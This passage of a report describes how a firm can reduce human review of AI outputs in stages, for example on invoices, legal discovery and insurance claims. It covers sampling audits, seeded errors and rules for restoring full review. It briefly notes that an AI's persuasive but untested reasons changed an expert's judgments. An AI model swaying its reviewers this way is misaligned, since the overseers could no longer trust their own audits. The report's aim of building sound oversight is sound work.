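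A week later, the parties in *James v. Cerebras* agreed to much stricter terms, described in eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026). They must disclose the model's version and every instruction given to it, and report any change to the instructions within three business days. They must also sample the discarded documents at 95% confidence with a two-point margin of error, and they expect an elusion rate of no more than 3%.

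The human team in the Redgrave study would have met that limit. It missed 26 of the 73 relevant documents in the expert's sample and discarded about 880 documents in all, which gives an elusion rate of 2.95%. The Cerebras agreement also calls for reporting recall, according to the podcast Meet and Confer with Kelly Twigger. That would have revealed the problem, because the team found only about 64% of the relevant documents.

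Courts sometimes allow audits of human decisions too. In June 2025, a judge let Uber examine samples of plaintiffs' social media activity to check whether their lawyers had correctly decided what was relevant, according to JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases*.

This precedent supports reducing review of work that ends in a yes-or-no decision or a label, such as invoices, alerts and some claims. It offers much less support for reducing review of drafted reports. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) gives three reasons: checking a draft can take as long as writing it, each draft is unique, and a single invented citation can be serious even if such errors are rare. A consulting firm could still sample the citations in its reports, but a good result wouldn't justify publishing the conclusions unread.

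### Withdrawing review in stages

A firm can gather the evidence it needs while it reduces review in steps. The table shows a possible path for a firm with 10,000 invoices a month and a threshold of 0.85%.

| Stage | What people do | What the firm learns |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel running | Code the same invoices as the AI, without seeing its answers | How often the AI and the staff are wrong |
| Review of everything | Review every AI output before use | How many errors reviewers find, and where |
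| Flags and a sample | Review flagged invoices and recode a random sample of the rest | How many errors escape the flags |
| Sampling alone | Recode a random sample | Whether the error rate stays low |

In the first stage, the firm uses the staff's codes. Suppose the AI and the staff both code 2,000 invoices and disagree on 100. A third expert decides that only the AI was wrong on 30, only the staff on 64, and both on 6. The expert also recodes 300 of the invoices on which they agreed and finds three where both made the same mistake, which suggests about 19 among all 1,900. In total, the AI made about 55 errors (2.8%) and the staff about 89 (4.5%). The AI made fewer errors than the staff, but its error rate is still well above the threshold, so someone should check its work.

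In the second stage, the firm adds seeded errors to the queue to help it estimate the AI's error rate from the reviewers' corrections. It can also find out whether low confidence scores or failed automated checks would have flagged the errors reviewers found. If these signals would have missed a third of those errors, the firm isn't ready for the next stage.

Having an AI flag outputs for human review can greatly reduce reviewers' work if it flags the right ones. Sinha, Ranganathan and colleagues (2026), in *Human-on-the-Loop Orchestration for AI-Assisted Legal Discovery*, simulated an AI that sends uncertain documents to lawyers. The risk of losing the legal protection of confidential documents fell by up to 61% compared with using the AI alone, and lawyers read fewer than a quarter of the documents. But the simulation was preliminary and used artificial documents.

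In the third stage, the firm recodes at least 352 random unflagged invoices, and more if its experts miss some errors. It should also plant errors in the AI's output before the automated checks run, to see how many the checks flag. Some invoices should always go to a person, such as large payments and kinds the AI hasn't handled before. The law requires a person for some decisions, such as denying medical care in California, so a firm can't remove human review from those.

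The final stage still involves some human work. Suppose the AI's true error rate is 0.2% and the firm recodes 150 random invoices a month, which takes 7.5 hours instead of the 167 needed to review everything. It decides to resume full review if it finds two or more errors in a month. If the error rate jumps to 2%, the firm has about an 80% chance of noticing in the first month. If nothing changes, it has about a 4% chance of resuming review unnecessarily. (These figures assume that the people recoding the invoices find every error.)

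The firm should write down its rules for restoring full review before it needs them, because a manager who has just announced the savings will be tempted to explain away two errors as bad luck. A single very costly error should also bring back full review. A new version of the model, a change to its instructions or a new kind of work should do the same, at least for the affected invoices. Running the new version on invoices the firm has already audited is an easy first test, but the firm also needs a fresh sample, since the audited invoices contain only last year's problems.

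### Objections

One objection to removing human review is that nobody is accountable for a decision nobody reviewed. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026), argues that human review reflects the supervising lawyer's responsibility for how the AI classifies confidential documents. But a signature on each item doesn't guarantee accountability, as Cigna's batches of denials showed. The person who chose the threshold and decided to continue without review can answer for those choices and use the audit results to defend them.

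This reply is less convincing to a customer the AI has wronged. At an error rate of 0.85%, an insurer that decides 10,000 claims a month gets 85 wrong, and each of those customers needs someone with the time and authority to review their claim again. An insurer that removes review therefore has to keep enough experienced staff to handle appeals. Many wronged customers won't appeal, so random samples also need to cover denied claims.

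Experts may also disagree about what counts as an error. In the Redgrave study, the expert reconsidered 151 documents that he had marked irrelevant and the AI had marked relevant, this time with the AI's reasons in front of him. He changed ten to relevant. Cameron points out that nobody tested whether the AI's reasons were right or merely persuasive, which is why auditors should decide before they see the AI's answer. Even one person's judgments vary. Cormack and Grossman cite a case in which an archivist judged the same documents twice. Of the documents he selected at least once, he selected between 60% and 81% both times, depending on the category.

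If two qualified experts disagree on 5% of claims, no audit can show that an AI is wrong on less than 0.85% of them. The firm could count only the errors that both experts identify independently, and set its threshold for those. It could also test whether the AI disagrees with each expert more often than the experts disagree with each other. If it doesn't, the firm has some reason to treat the AI as it would another competent expert, but still can't say how often the AI or either expert is right.

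The hardest objection to answer is that people who stop reviewing will forget how. Recoding invoices from scratch is good practice, but 7.5 hours a month shared among ten bookkeepers is only 45 minutes each. The firm could have trainees code more invoices than the audit requires and treat the extra time as training. At a minimum, the firm has to be able to return to full review. For these invoices, that would take 167 hours of work a month from people who can still recognise a wrong code.
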